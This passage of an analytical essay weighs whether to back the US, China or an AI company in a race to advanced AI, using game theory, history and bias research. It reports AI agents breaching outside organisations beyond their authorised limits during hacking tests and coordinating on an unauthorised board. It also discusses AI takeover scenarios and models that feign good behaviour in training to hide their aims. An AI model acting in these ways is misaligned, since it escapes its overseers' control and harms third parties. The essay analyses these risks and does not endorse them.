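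Theft is the best-documented problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels for AI companies, on which only those at the top level could withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. They say that companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and could not reach four or five within a few months. A thief would still need the skill to use and improve the stolen model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect that a state facing domination by a rival would consider sabotage, or even missile strikes on data centres, which could erase the leader's margin without giving the attacker a better system.

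Some invented figures show how this affects the estimate. Suppose the favoured actor has a 0.75 chance of having the best systems at the decisive moment, but then a one-in-four chance of losing the lead to the rival. Suppose too that if the rival is ahead, there is a 0.15 chance that the favoured actor takes the lead from it. The favoured actor's chance of leading in the end is then

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.60$$

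which is the figure in the illustrative example. To raise it to 0.70, as backing does in that example, the strategist would have to raise the actor's chance of having the best systems from 0.75 to about 0.92. She needs seventeen points of technical advantage to gain ten points of actual leadership, because part of whatever she adds ends up with the rival. She would get the same ten points by improving security until the favoured actor's chance of keeping a lead rose from 75 to about 88 per cent.

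Because nationalisation moves the lead from a company to a state, a strategist who lists companies and governments separately should give the government a share of the chance that a company it regulates will lead. The US government has already ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models, so that share should not be tiny, though nobody has a good way to estimate it.

A new president or chief executive may change how the leading actor behaves without changing which actor leads. The next American presidential term begins in January 2029, so anyone who wants the United States to lead and expects the decisive moment to come after that is backing an administration that nobody has elected yet. Company leadership can change faster. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The strategist can treat each possible successor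 as a separate leader with its own probability, or average over them when she estimates the actor's conditional value. Doing both counts the same uncertainty twice.

### What happens when the rival responds

Helping one side can change what the other side does. The game that Abraham and colleagues describe is a simple way to see how much this matters. As before, A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, c is the loss both countries suffer if either accelerates, and x is the chance that a country comes first when it alone holds back. Each country chooses without knowing the other's choice, and if both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first.

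This example uses invented payoffs of A = 10 and B = 2, with x = 0.3. The table gives the expected payoff to country 1, then to country 2.

| Illustrative payoffs | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to the baseline | 6, 6 | 4.4 − c, 7.6 − c |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7.6 − c, 4.4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

If c is 1, a country gets 6.6 by accelerating alone and 6 if both hold back. If its rival accelerates, it gets 5 by accelerating too and 3.4 by holding back. Each country therefore accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 2, accelerating alone brings only 5.6, so neither country has a reason to change when both are holding back. The same is true when both are accelerating, since each gets 4 and would get 2.4 by slowing down alone. The RAND researchers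 call this a coordination game, because the countries can stay at either pace and need some way to settle on the better one.

The danger therefore has to be large enough, and both governments have to believe it is. Each must also believe the other is holding back, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation will need ways to verify this.

They then let the game run for many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then the countries collect interim benefits from ordinary AI progress. Write n for the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and g for the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B). In each round without AGI, a country gets C if both hold back, D if both accelerate and F if it alone accelerates. Suppose each country promises to hold back until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. Cooperation is stable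 if

$$c + \frac{n}{1-n}(C-D) > (1-n)\,g + n(F-D)$$

The left side is the danger avoided plus the interim benefits of continued cooperation. The right side is a country's gain from breaking the agreement, which is a better chance of being first if AGI arrives immediately and one round of higher interim benefits if it doesn't.

With the invented payoffs above and c at 1, suppose that joint restraint is worth 0.1 more per round than joint acceleration, and that accelerating alone is worth 0.5 more than joint acceleration. If there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, the left side is 1.9 and the right side 0.61, so the agreement holds. If the chance is 80 per cent, the two sides are about 1.03 and 1.38, and each country does better by breaking the agreement. While AGI is distant, the agreement lasts because there are many future rounds in which to punish a cheat. Once AGI is close,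 few rounds are likely to remain, so the threat of punishment deters less. Rivals may therefore break an early agreement when keeping it matters most.

The strategist can also use the game to estimate how much her help will change the odds. With x at 0.3, a country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7. If the rival also accelerates, the chance stays at 0.5 and both countries bear the extra danger. Estimates of what backing can achieve often leave out this second case.

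Suppose the strategist in the main illustrative example gains ten points only if the rival does not respond, and nothing if the rival matches her, while the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.25 either way. If the rival's conditional value is 0.1, backing is the better choice only if she can expect at least half of that gain, which means the rival must be less than about 50% likely to match her. If the rival's conditional value is 0.5, backing is the worse choice even with the full gain. If matching makes the race even more dangerous, as seems likely, she needs to be more confident that the rival will hold back.

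The countries in the game are identical. They start level, although in reality the United States is several months ahead, and they gain the same amount from winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may differ in what they would gain and in how much of the danger they could push onto others. Even with unequal payoffs, A and B would measure only what each country gains for itself. The game leaves out how well a winner would treat everyone else, so it can help the strategist predict what rivals will do but not decide which of them to prefer.

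### When the rival might hold back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs in steps. They warn that only the order of the payoffs should carry much weight. The figures below are for one country, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| Payoff to one country | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding cooperation |
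|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They lower the payoff when both race because they think a race adds several dangers that better alignment would not remove, such as nuclear instability and preventive war. They also think it weakens safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Testing whether a system is dangerous also does little good if nobody can stop its release. They lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff when neither races, since countries could then work together on safety techniques and on checking each other's compliance.

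The result is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. On the final figures, if one country's choice doesn't affect the other's, holding back is better as long as the rival's chance of racing is below two thirds. That threshold is sensitive to the last step, which added the gains from cooperation. Without those gains, racing is at least as good if the rival holds back and better if it races, so any chance that the rival races is enough to justify racing.

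Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly reply that a country's choice does affect its rival. They argue that racing persuades the other side that it must race too, while restraint leaves room for deterrence and agreements. Suppose that racing always provokes the rival to race. On the final figures, a country that races then gets 1 for certain, and one that holds back does better on average if the chance that its rival races anyway is below 80 per cent. Without the gains from cooperation, that threshold falls to two thirds. So if racing is very provocative, their argument can hold even for someone who doubts that cooperation would bring gains.

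The strongest reply is that the rival may have its own reasons to race. A Chinese lab may want revenue and prestige whatever Washington does, and a company that slows down alone still has domestic competitors. On this view, most of the danger will then exist anyway, and a country that joins the race adds only a little to it while greatly reducing the chance that its rival will dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, because they think nobody can be certain of that. That is fair, but a strategist who isn't certain can still think a rival is 85 per cent likely to race, and on their own figures she should then race.

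They have one way to resist this conclusion, since they note that some dangers of a race, such as human extinction, may be much worse than a rival's victory, and that their figures leave this out. If the payoff when both race fell below 0, holding back would be better even against a rival that was sure to race. The disagreement then depends on whether losing to the rival is worse than a race that could kill everyone, and on how much danger one more racer adds.

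They also argue that there was no race to AGI when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between labs and countries, and companies gave away the weights of many leading models. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence on investment supported the claim that China was racing to AGI. Chinese labs were still releasing strong open-weight models in 2026, including Kimi K2.6. But American officials now talk openly about winning, which gives Chinese planners who believe them more reason to race than in 2025.

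### Two imagined races

A strategist who thinks she is in a race may be wrong about what the rival is doing. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two American crash programmes that began with this mistake, one of which built the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support nuclear research, and many of the scientists who then built the bomb thought they were racing Hitler. But in June 1942 the Nazi leadership decided against a large bomb programme, because it would take three or four years and use materials and workers needed for the war effort. Belfield thinks the American programme may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

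The other case is the missile gap. In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that new intelligence in 1961 showed the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Belfield estimates that the American build-up came about five years earlier than it would have without the scare.

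In both cases the Americans were mostly right about what the rival could do and wrong about what it had decided to do. German scientists had discovered fission, and the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did. Similarly, the indexes of AI models can show that Chinese labs are several months behind, but they reveal little about whether the Chinese government has decided on an all-out effort. Belfield suggests looking for leading researchers who stop publishing, large new computing sites and jumps in government spending.

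The cases also bear on whether racing provokes a rival. The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the war, and Belfield credits espionage inside the Manhattan Project for that speed. In this case, American scientists who had hoped to beat Germany ended up helping a different rival catch up, despite wartime secrecy.

Belfield chose these two cases because the fears of a race were mistaken, so they cannot show how often such fears are. He adds other false alarms. The United States built more than 2,500 bombers in the 1950s, while the Soviet Union made only 93 of the long-range type that American analysts feared. The Soviet Union later ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the Americans were cheating on a treaty they were in fact keeping. He also mentions an error in the other direction, when American intelligence overestimated how long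 the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb, expecting it to take a decade. When a commenter objected that he had picked cases to fit his argument, Belfield agreed that his examples could not establish a pattern and said that he had meant them as a warning. They give the strategist a reason to investigate what the rival is doing, but no figure she can use in her estimate.

Another commenter made the harder objection that racing can be right even if the race turns out to be imaginary. In 1939 nobody in the United States could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the effort. Belfield accepts that the decision was defensible at the time but criticizes what happened afterwards. By late 1944 scientists at Los Alamos could tell there was no German bomb to beat, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, resigned. The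 American missile build-up also continued after 1961. A strategist who backs an AI leader because she fears a rival, and plans to stop if the fear proves unfounded, should therefore allow for the chance that she won't be able to stop.

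## Estimating how the world would go under each leader

The formula also requires the chance of catastrophe under each leader, and the value of the future under that leader if none occurs. Most people base these numbers on a general feeling about a country or company. Two people can argue about such feelings without finding out what they disagree about, so it helps to split the estimate into parts that can be judged on different evidence.

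### Five smaller estimates

The chance of catastrophe under each leader includes both loss of control and war. A leader affects the chance of loss of control through how much safety work it does and how willing it is to stop, and the chance of war mostly through how its rivals react to its lead.

A leader's conditional value has three parts: how likely the leader is to abuse concentrated power, how well people would live from day to day, and whether moral and political change would stay possible, so that later generations could correct the leader's mistakes. A rich and orderly dictatorship might do well on everyday welfare but very badly on the possibility of change.

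The conditional values in the illustrative example could have come from an estimate of this kind. Suppose a future without catastrophe can go in one of three ways. The ruler may abuse power so badly that the future is worth 0. People may live comfortably but have no way to change how they are ruled, which is worth 0.5. Or they may live comfortably and still be able to change how they are ruled, which is worth 1.

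| Illustrative chances | Favoured actor | Rival, mild view | Rival, harsh view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused power (worth 0) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Comfortable but closed (worth 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Comfortable and open (worth 1) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Conditional value | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A strategist who lowers the rival's score from 0.5 to 0.1 is therefore saying that severe tyranny is about four times as likely as she had thought, and she can look for evidence for or against that.

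### Everyday life in a future dominated by China

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* (OscarD, 2025) takes most of these parts in turn. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.) OscarD, who works on international AI governance, wanted to know whether his preference for an American lead came only from his friendships and background.

He thinks people would probably live fairly well. Governments police speech because they fear losing power, and the party's leaders would have less to fear from protest if everybody knew that nobody could overthrow them. Central planning has usually been less inventive than markets, but a superintelligent planner could at least avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He argues that the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs, which he calls deeply tragic, would count for little in the total, because he expects nearly all of the trillions of people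 in such a future to be culturally Han Chinese, the party having assimilated its minorities or left them out of the settlement of space.

The argument about minorities works only for someone who cares solely about welfare. OscarD says the picture looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake. His argument about repression matters more, because others who are relaxed about a Chinese lead also rely on it. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the person in control of an AI that compressed thousands of years of progress into a few years.

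History gives this limited support. OscarD concedes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, even when firmly entrenched. A commenter on another essay, *Beating China to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), points out that late in his life, when nobody could threaten him, Mao Zedong still encouraged students and workers to attack officials of his own party. The commenter saw this as a sign of sincere political ideals. If so, a ruler with ideals and nothing to fear can still do enormous harm. Xi's own family suffered in those years. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that Xi learned to make sure he was on the winning side.

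There is better evidence about how the party uses AI today. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights advocate, told Lawfare that the government records what people say online and where they go, and analyses the records to predict who might threaten it. Anthropic expects a Chinese lead to bring automated repression on a large scale. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, worries about people outside China as well. He told the Carnegie Endowment that if China dominated the global market, its models would spread the party's outlook to other countries.

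People who defend China's record usually point to living standards. In *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to develop AGI before China does?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant notes that China has eliminated malaria and nearly eliminated child malnutrition, while both remain common in India, which was richer than China in the 1970s. Another replies that Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast, first as right-wing dictatorships and, in South Korea's case, later as a democracy. A commenter cites the World Happiness Report, which ranks China 68th of 147 countries with a score of 5.9, behind Taiwan at 6.7 and South Korea at 6.0. China came first in a 2023 Ipsos survey, but the survey was conducted online and so missed much of the poorer half of the country.

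By these measures life under the party is about average, but they describe a government that needs its workers. If AI did nearly all the work, the government would need them much less. OscarD worries that the party might then neglect people who had no political power, though he leans towards thinking it would still share the wealth. He would be more surprised if the United States let its people become destitute than if the party did.

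Some of his readers expect the opposite, because the Chinese party is at least nominally communist and American wealth has gone increasingly to the rich. Replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025; USG means the US government) show the same disagreement. One commenter says that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to stimulate the economy by helping consumers. The commenter adds that American voters could turn to a guaranteed income within an election or two if AI ruined their prospects, whereas the Chinese public has no such way to change course.

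### Whether people could still change their minds

OscarD nonetheless concludes that a future dominated by the party would lose most of what the future could be worth. He thinks the best futures would be very different from the present, and that reaching them will take moral discoveries comparable to recognizing the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals. In his view, most such discoveries began in the West, and a society with many competing ideas is more likely to make new ones. Taiwan shares much of China's culture and does far better on these measures, so he blames the party's system of government, rather than Chinese values, for the difference.

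When a reader asked for evidence that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, OscarD admitted that the claim rested on general impressions. Another reader brought up Mohism, an ancient Chinese school whose ethics resemble utilitarianism. A third objected that he treats the party's present outlook as permanent, although the beliefs of China's leaders have changed greatly several times in the past century. OscarD replied that whoever controls superintelligent AI could use it to lock in their values, so later leaders might not be free to change them.

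His argument is stronger if it leaves Western philosophy out. When one person or a few people hold all the power, nobody else can correct them, however good their country's universities are. In another Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, somebody suggested that China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States. Somebody else asked in reply whether anyone on a Chinese forum could safely suggest the reverse. But the same objection applies to any leader with a decisive strategic advantage and no checks on its power, including an American one. Another of OscarD's readers asked whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy after building AGI. OscarD agreed that the danger is real, but said a country at risk of becoming autocratic is still better than one that already is.

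The advice can depend on how bad a comfortable but closed society would be. In the illustrative example it is worth 0.5. OscarD thinks the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be astronomical, so someone who agrees with him might score the closed society at 0.1. With the chances in the table unchanged, the favoured actor's conditional value falls to 0.72 and the rival's, on the mild view, falls to 0.26. Backing the favoured actor is then worth about 0.437 and doing nothing about 0.429, so the advice switches to backing the favoured actor even though her forecast of how the rival would behave is the same. The two options are equally good when the closed society is worth about 0.26.

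### A party that wants brakes

The party's determination to keep power is the main reason to fear its lead, but some people think that determination could also make the world safer. They argue that a government that tolerates no rivals would treat an AI it couldn't control as a rival, and would be more willing to shut it down than a government that leaves AI to private companies.

The factual basis for this argument comes from Shih's interview with Patel. Ding Xuexiang, the senior official who oversees Chinese technology policy, said in a speech at Davos that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. According to Shih, the party fears that somebody, perhaps even a party member, will use AI to undermine it, and it will want every government agency and company that uses AI to have people who can stop it. He is almost certain that someone at DeepSeek, the best-known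 Chinese AI company, can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this. One of OscarD's commenters adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, met a member of the Politburo who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously, and that Hinton came away thinking China was more likely than the United States to act on it. China has also turned down Nvidia's H200 chips since Washington allowed their sale, so it will sometimes accept slower progress to serve another national aim.

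But the brakes that Shih describes are for censorship. When Patel asked what would make someone shut a model down, Shih's example was one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. An official trained to notice forbidden content might not notice an AI that was hiding its aims, since it would have reason to produce acceptable content. Shih also expects the party to invest heavily in AI and help DeepSeek obtain chips. The brakes also depend on officials being willing to report bad news, but subordinates in authoritarian systems often hide problems, and China has punished people who publicised real ones. An engineer there can warn superiors but not the public, so a warning does no good if the superiors don't want to hear it.

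Even if the brakes work, they may not change the strategist's advice, because the value of avoiding catastrophe depends on what comes afterwards. In the illustrative example with the rival at 0.1, if its brakes remove every risk of catastrophe whenever it leads, doing nothing is worth 0.424 and backing the favoured actor is worth 0.45, so she should still back the favoured actor. A strategist who expects tyranny from the rival gains little from its caution, and the party's brakes matter most to people who think life under it would be tolerable.

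### Which China, which America

An estimate of how China would behave if it led has to describe the kind of world in which China leads. People often imagine today's world with the two countries' positions swapped. This is a conditioning error, because they estimate the outcome for the average case when China leads only in unusual ones.

OscarD notes that because the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing hard. A narrow lead leaves little time for safety work, so the chance of catastrophe would be higher than under a typical American lead, even if Chinese engineers were just as careful. A Chinese lead would probably also come from a centralised national effort, which might reduce racing between Chinese companies, though he thinks this effect is weak.

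To illustrate how much this could matter with separate, invented figures, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.10 when the leader is far ahead and 0.30 when the race is close, whoever leads. If half of American leads are wide but only a tenth of Chinese leads are, the chance of catastrophe is 0.20 under the United States and 0.28 under China. The eight-point difference comes entirely from how often each country's lead is wide.

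The strategist would also be wrong to count those eight points as a benefit of helping the United States. Her help matters most in a close race, where it might turn a narrow Chinese lead into a narrow American one, and the chance of catastrophe would be 0.30 either way. To lower that chance, she would have to widen the lead. According to one reply to Tomás B., people usually choose between an American AGI that China matches in six to twelve months and one that it matches in three to six, and rarely between AGI in the United States and AGI in China.

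A country's current government is also a poor guide to how the country will behave over decades. *Beating China to ASI* assumes that AI will obey at least one human and that its effects will be at least as large as the industrial revolution's. It asks which country the rest of us should hope reaches artificial superintelligence first.

| How superintelligence changes power | Country the author would prefer to be first |
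|---|---|
| One person controls the strongest AI | Neither, since it depends on that person's character |
| The strongest AI rules and looks after many people's interests | Neither |
| Several projects reach the same level | Neither, since being first brings no lasting advantage |
| One company becomes a kind of world government, run by its shareholders | United States |
| Attack adverts and foreign manipulation corrupt elections | China, weakly |
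| Elites no longer fear strikes or revolts and abandon democracy | United States, slightly |
| AI gives voters and officials far better advice | Little difference |
| Governments carry on much as they are | United States, clearly |

The author thinks that the last case is the least likely, and that leaders differ much more within each country than the two countries differ from each other. Even so, the United States comes out ahead three times in the table and China once, so a strategist who thought all eight cases equally likely would still prefer an American lead by a small margin. The author's preference in the shareholder case is partly that of an American investor, the kind of own-side bias discussed in the next section.

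Comparisons of individual leaders are hard to defend. The essay offers Deng Xiaoping and Ronald Reagan as leaders who were fairly free of psychopathy, and a reader objected that Deng approved the crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters in 1989. The argument that followed was over whether Deng had allowed more freedom than his own interests required. If well-informed people can't agree about the character of a leader who died in 1997, a strategist can't expect to judge accurately the character of whoever holds power when AI becomes decisive.

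Institutions are easier to compare. The United States gives citizenship to nearly a million people a year, while China gives it to almost nobody. Another reader points out that an AI serving the American national interest would therefore serve a group that outsiders can join. That could matter to someone who belongs to neither country, as Tomás B. did when he asked his question. But the same person might notice that American administrations readily put American interests first and that outsiders have little say in choosing them.

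Even good institutions may not last long enough. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread on American AGI calculates that a system with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each period has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459 of them. If each period is a four-year presidential term, that is about 1,800 years, a short time for anyone who cares about the very long run. A superintelligent AI could improve these odds by protecting a good constitution, but a tyrant with the same protection would also be more likely to stay in power.

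### When a person seizes power

Conditioning matters most when the leader has used AI to take over. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 5 per cent of the people in a position to seize power would rule cruelly, and that these people are twenty times as likely as the others to seize it. Then just over half of those who seize power would be cruel. So we can infer little about how a dictator would behave from the decency of the average politician or chief executive.

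In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Tom Davidson (2025) uses this reasoning to argue that a person who seized power might treat the world worse than an AI that did the same. He starts from the claim that today's AI systems behave better than most people do. Evolution often rewarded human selfishness, while developers mostly reward AI for being honest and helpful, and they can monitor its behaviour much more closely than society can monitor people's.

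He then applies the condition to both sides. An AI that takes over is probably worse than the average AI, because its developers' methods must have failed. Possible AI values also vary very widely, so the bad cases could be very bad. But Davidson thinks whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts human correction and respects the law, and only partly on how good its aims are. If so, a takeover is strong evidence that the AI was disobedient and weaker evidence that its aims were bad.

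He thinks the selection is harsher for humans, because the people most willing to take over the world tend to be self-obsessed and ruthless. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, but he seriously worries that training AI on automatically scored tasks, as developers increasingly do, might produce systems that want to finish tasks well and have little interest in kindness.

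Many readers on the forum LessWrong, where the piece also appeared as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, thought he relied too much on how AI behaves now. They argued that a capable system with bad aims would behave well during training because good behaviour is rewarded, so its behaviour would be little evidence of its aims. Others argued that an AI takeover is far more likely than a human one to cause human extinction. They said that most of what people want involves other people, even if some only want to be feared, and that a surviving humanity could one day recover from a tyrant. One reader answered that Hitler had needed many people's cooperation, and that a dictator who could replace them with machines might keep very few alive.

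Another reply said that the aims of an AI that took over would depend on how hard alignment is. They would probably be fairly decent if alignment is easy, but probably not if it is hard. The conditioning argument then counts against Davidson, because takeovers are more likely if alignment is hard. Someone who learned that an AI had seized power should conclude that alignment was probably hard and that the AI's aims were probably bad.

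Davidson's view also affects whether loss of control belongs at zero on the scale, where this comparison has put it. If every catastrophe in the illustrative example is an AI takeover, and a strategist thinks such a future would be worth 0.23 or more on average, then backing the favoured actor is at least as good as doing nothing even with the rival at 0.5, because the extra danger reduces expected value by less. But 0.23 is a high value to expect from a system that has just escaped its makers, and Davidson's argument requires only that the AI be better than a human tyrant.

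### Companies as leaders

The chief executive of a leading AI company would be well placed to take over. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, puts the chance that such a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 per cent if humans keep control of AI, and higher if small groups are counted too. In its more hopeful ending, the government partly nationalises AI and a small committee controls it, but *AI 2027* still treats this concentration of power as undesirable.

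Some people in the discussion with Tomás B. trust the executives more than the politicians. One notes that Sam Altman has long supported a basic income and that Dario Amodei has written at length about curing diseases and helping poor countries. The commenter admits this could be posturing, but thinks it is too detailed to be only that. But an executive who meant to keep power would have good reason to write the same things, so the essays should change a strategist's estimate only slightly.

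She would learn more by asking who could stop the executive. Employees can resign or go to the press, and workers at Google and Microsoft have protested against military contracts. Courts and regulators have power over a company that they would not have over a government that ignored them. But none of these checks would remain if AI replaced most of the employees and the company became stronger than the state. How well the world would go if a company led therefore depends heavily on whether the government takes control before that happens.

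### If the builder makes no difference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, reject all of these comparisons because they think it makes no difference how well-meaning the builders are. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they answer no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They argue that present methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that the AI's preferences won't come from whoever is closest to it. Engineers usually solve problems like this by trial and error, but a first serious error with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. The Chernobyl reactor exploded even though its operators had safety manuals and the machine was well understood, and nobody understands AI well enough to write such a manual.

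Their claim puts the chance of catastrophe in the formula close to 1 for every leader. The conditional values then hardly matter, because the futures they apply to are very unlikely. Someone who accepts this should judge every option by whether it makes superintelligence less likely to be built.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on their confidence that no builder could succeed. If Amodei is right about what an extra year or two of alignment work could do, a leader's caution and the size of its lead still matter. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that humanity can stop once world leaders recognise the danger. So even on their view it matters who holds power, because some leaders would recognise the danger and stop sooner than others.

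### How developers have behaved so far

Evidence about safety conduct should help in estimating the chance of catastrophe under each leader, and American companies have the better record on paper. In April 2025, someone replying to Tomás B. asked where China's equivalents were to the British and American AI safety institutes, or to the plans in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Other participants pointed to a 2024 report in which Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, found that Chinese debate about AI safety sometimes covers human extinction. In July 2025, Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models.

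That same month the Future of Life Institute, a charity whose president is Max Tegmark, published grades that independent experts had given to seven companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), both failed. The gap between the best and worst American companies was therefore larger than the gap between the worst American companies and the Chinese ones. The institute warned that its grades rewarded voluntary disclosure, which is less customary in China, where companies also answer to more state regulation. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of human-level AI, which is the situation that matters most here.

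Published plans also change. Anthropic, which came top, removed its promise to pause without adequate safeguards in February 2026.

The incidents of 2026 happened at the companies with the best grades. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. A week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, and reported a fourth incident in September.

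No Chinese company has disclosed anything comparable, but there are likelier explanations than Chinese developers being more careful. Their models lag furthest behind in hacking, so their agents may not yet be able to do this kind of damage, and a Chinese company would have less reason to publish an incident. Another participant in the discussion with Tomás B. expects AI development in China to be more opaque for the same reasons that made it hard to learn how COVID-19 began. Judging companies only by their number of disclosed incidents would penalise those that report them.

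OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and it later shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence than a published framework. But OpenAI made them while it had competitors, customers who could leave, and a Senate investigation into the breach. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would have none of these to worry about. The record is therefore some evidence of how careful each company will be on the way to very powerful AI, and so of the chance of losing control, but it is very little evidence of what anyone would do with the power afterwards. To estimate that, the strategist would do better to ask which restraints would still work once the leader was far ahead, for example, whether anyone could still dismiss its head and whether an automated army would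 obey the courts.

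## Checking for bias toward one's own side

A leader's conditional value is a judgement, and most of the people who make it are citizens, employees or funders of one of the candidates. Psychologists have good evidence for own-side bias, the tendency to judge one's own country, company or group as more benign or more important than outsiders do. Amodei, who argues that democracies must stay ahead, runs a company that would do the leading. OscarD compared a Chinese future with an American one partly because he distrusted his own preference.

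A strategist deciding whether to back her own government has to look for bias toward it before she acts, because experience will not correct the bias in time. A weather forecaster who exaggerates the chance of rain finds out within days, but a strategist who overrates her government will learn of the mistake only after it has the power she helped it get. She will never see how the rival would have used that power.

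### Sharing out the credit for a war

Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,338 people from eight Allied and three Axis countries for *Competing national memories of World War II*. They asked people from the Allied countries what percentage of the victory their own country was responsible for. Russians said 75 per cent on average, Americans 54 and Britons 51. The eight averages added up to 309 per cent. The researchers then asked the same people to divide 100 per cent among the eight countries and the rest of the Allies. The Americans now gave the United States 37 per cent and the Britons gave Britain 29, while the Russians still claimed 64. The shares the eight groups gave their own countries still added up to 191 per cent.

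The true shares cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so some of these groups must have claimed too much, though the total doesn't show which. Most of the national groups correctly answered about 90 per cent of a set of factual questions about the war, so ignorance of the basic facts doesn't explain the excess.

People may also overrate their own side because they know more about it, and not only out of vanity. Germans claimed 64 per cent of the Axis war effort, which seems an unlikely source of pride. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes experiments in which people exaggerated the contribution of made-up territories when those were the ones they knew most about or had most in mind. An American strategist probably knows much more about how courts, newspapers and elections restrain an American president than about how Chinese officials restrain one another, so she could overrate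 her own side's safeguards even if she weren't patriotic.

A larger study gives weaker evidence. Franklin Zaromb's team, in *We Made History* (2018), asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country had contributed. Swiss students said 11 per cent on average, Americans 30 and Russians 61, and the averages for all 35 countries added up to 1,156 per cent. According to a blog post, *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, the question was vague and students may not have thought of their answers as shares of a single total. The three highest averages, according to the post, also came from Russia, Britain and India, which probably did contribute more than Norway or New Zealand. A large claim is therefore not proof of bias. The war study avoids part of this criticism, because its second question made people divide up a fixed total.

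### Explaining what the other side wants

A strategist who rates a rival is partly guessing at its motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people on both sides of real conflicts why each side fights. In the first of five studies, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the other one. They rated their own party as driven more by love of its own side than by hatred of the other (4.47 against 3.63), and the opposing party as driven more by hatred than by love (4.56 against 3.53).

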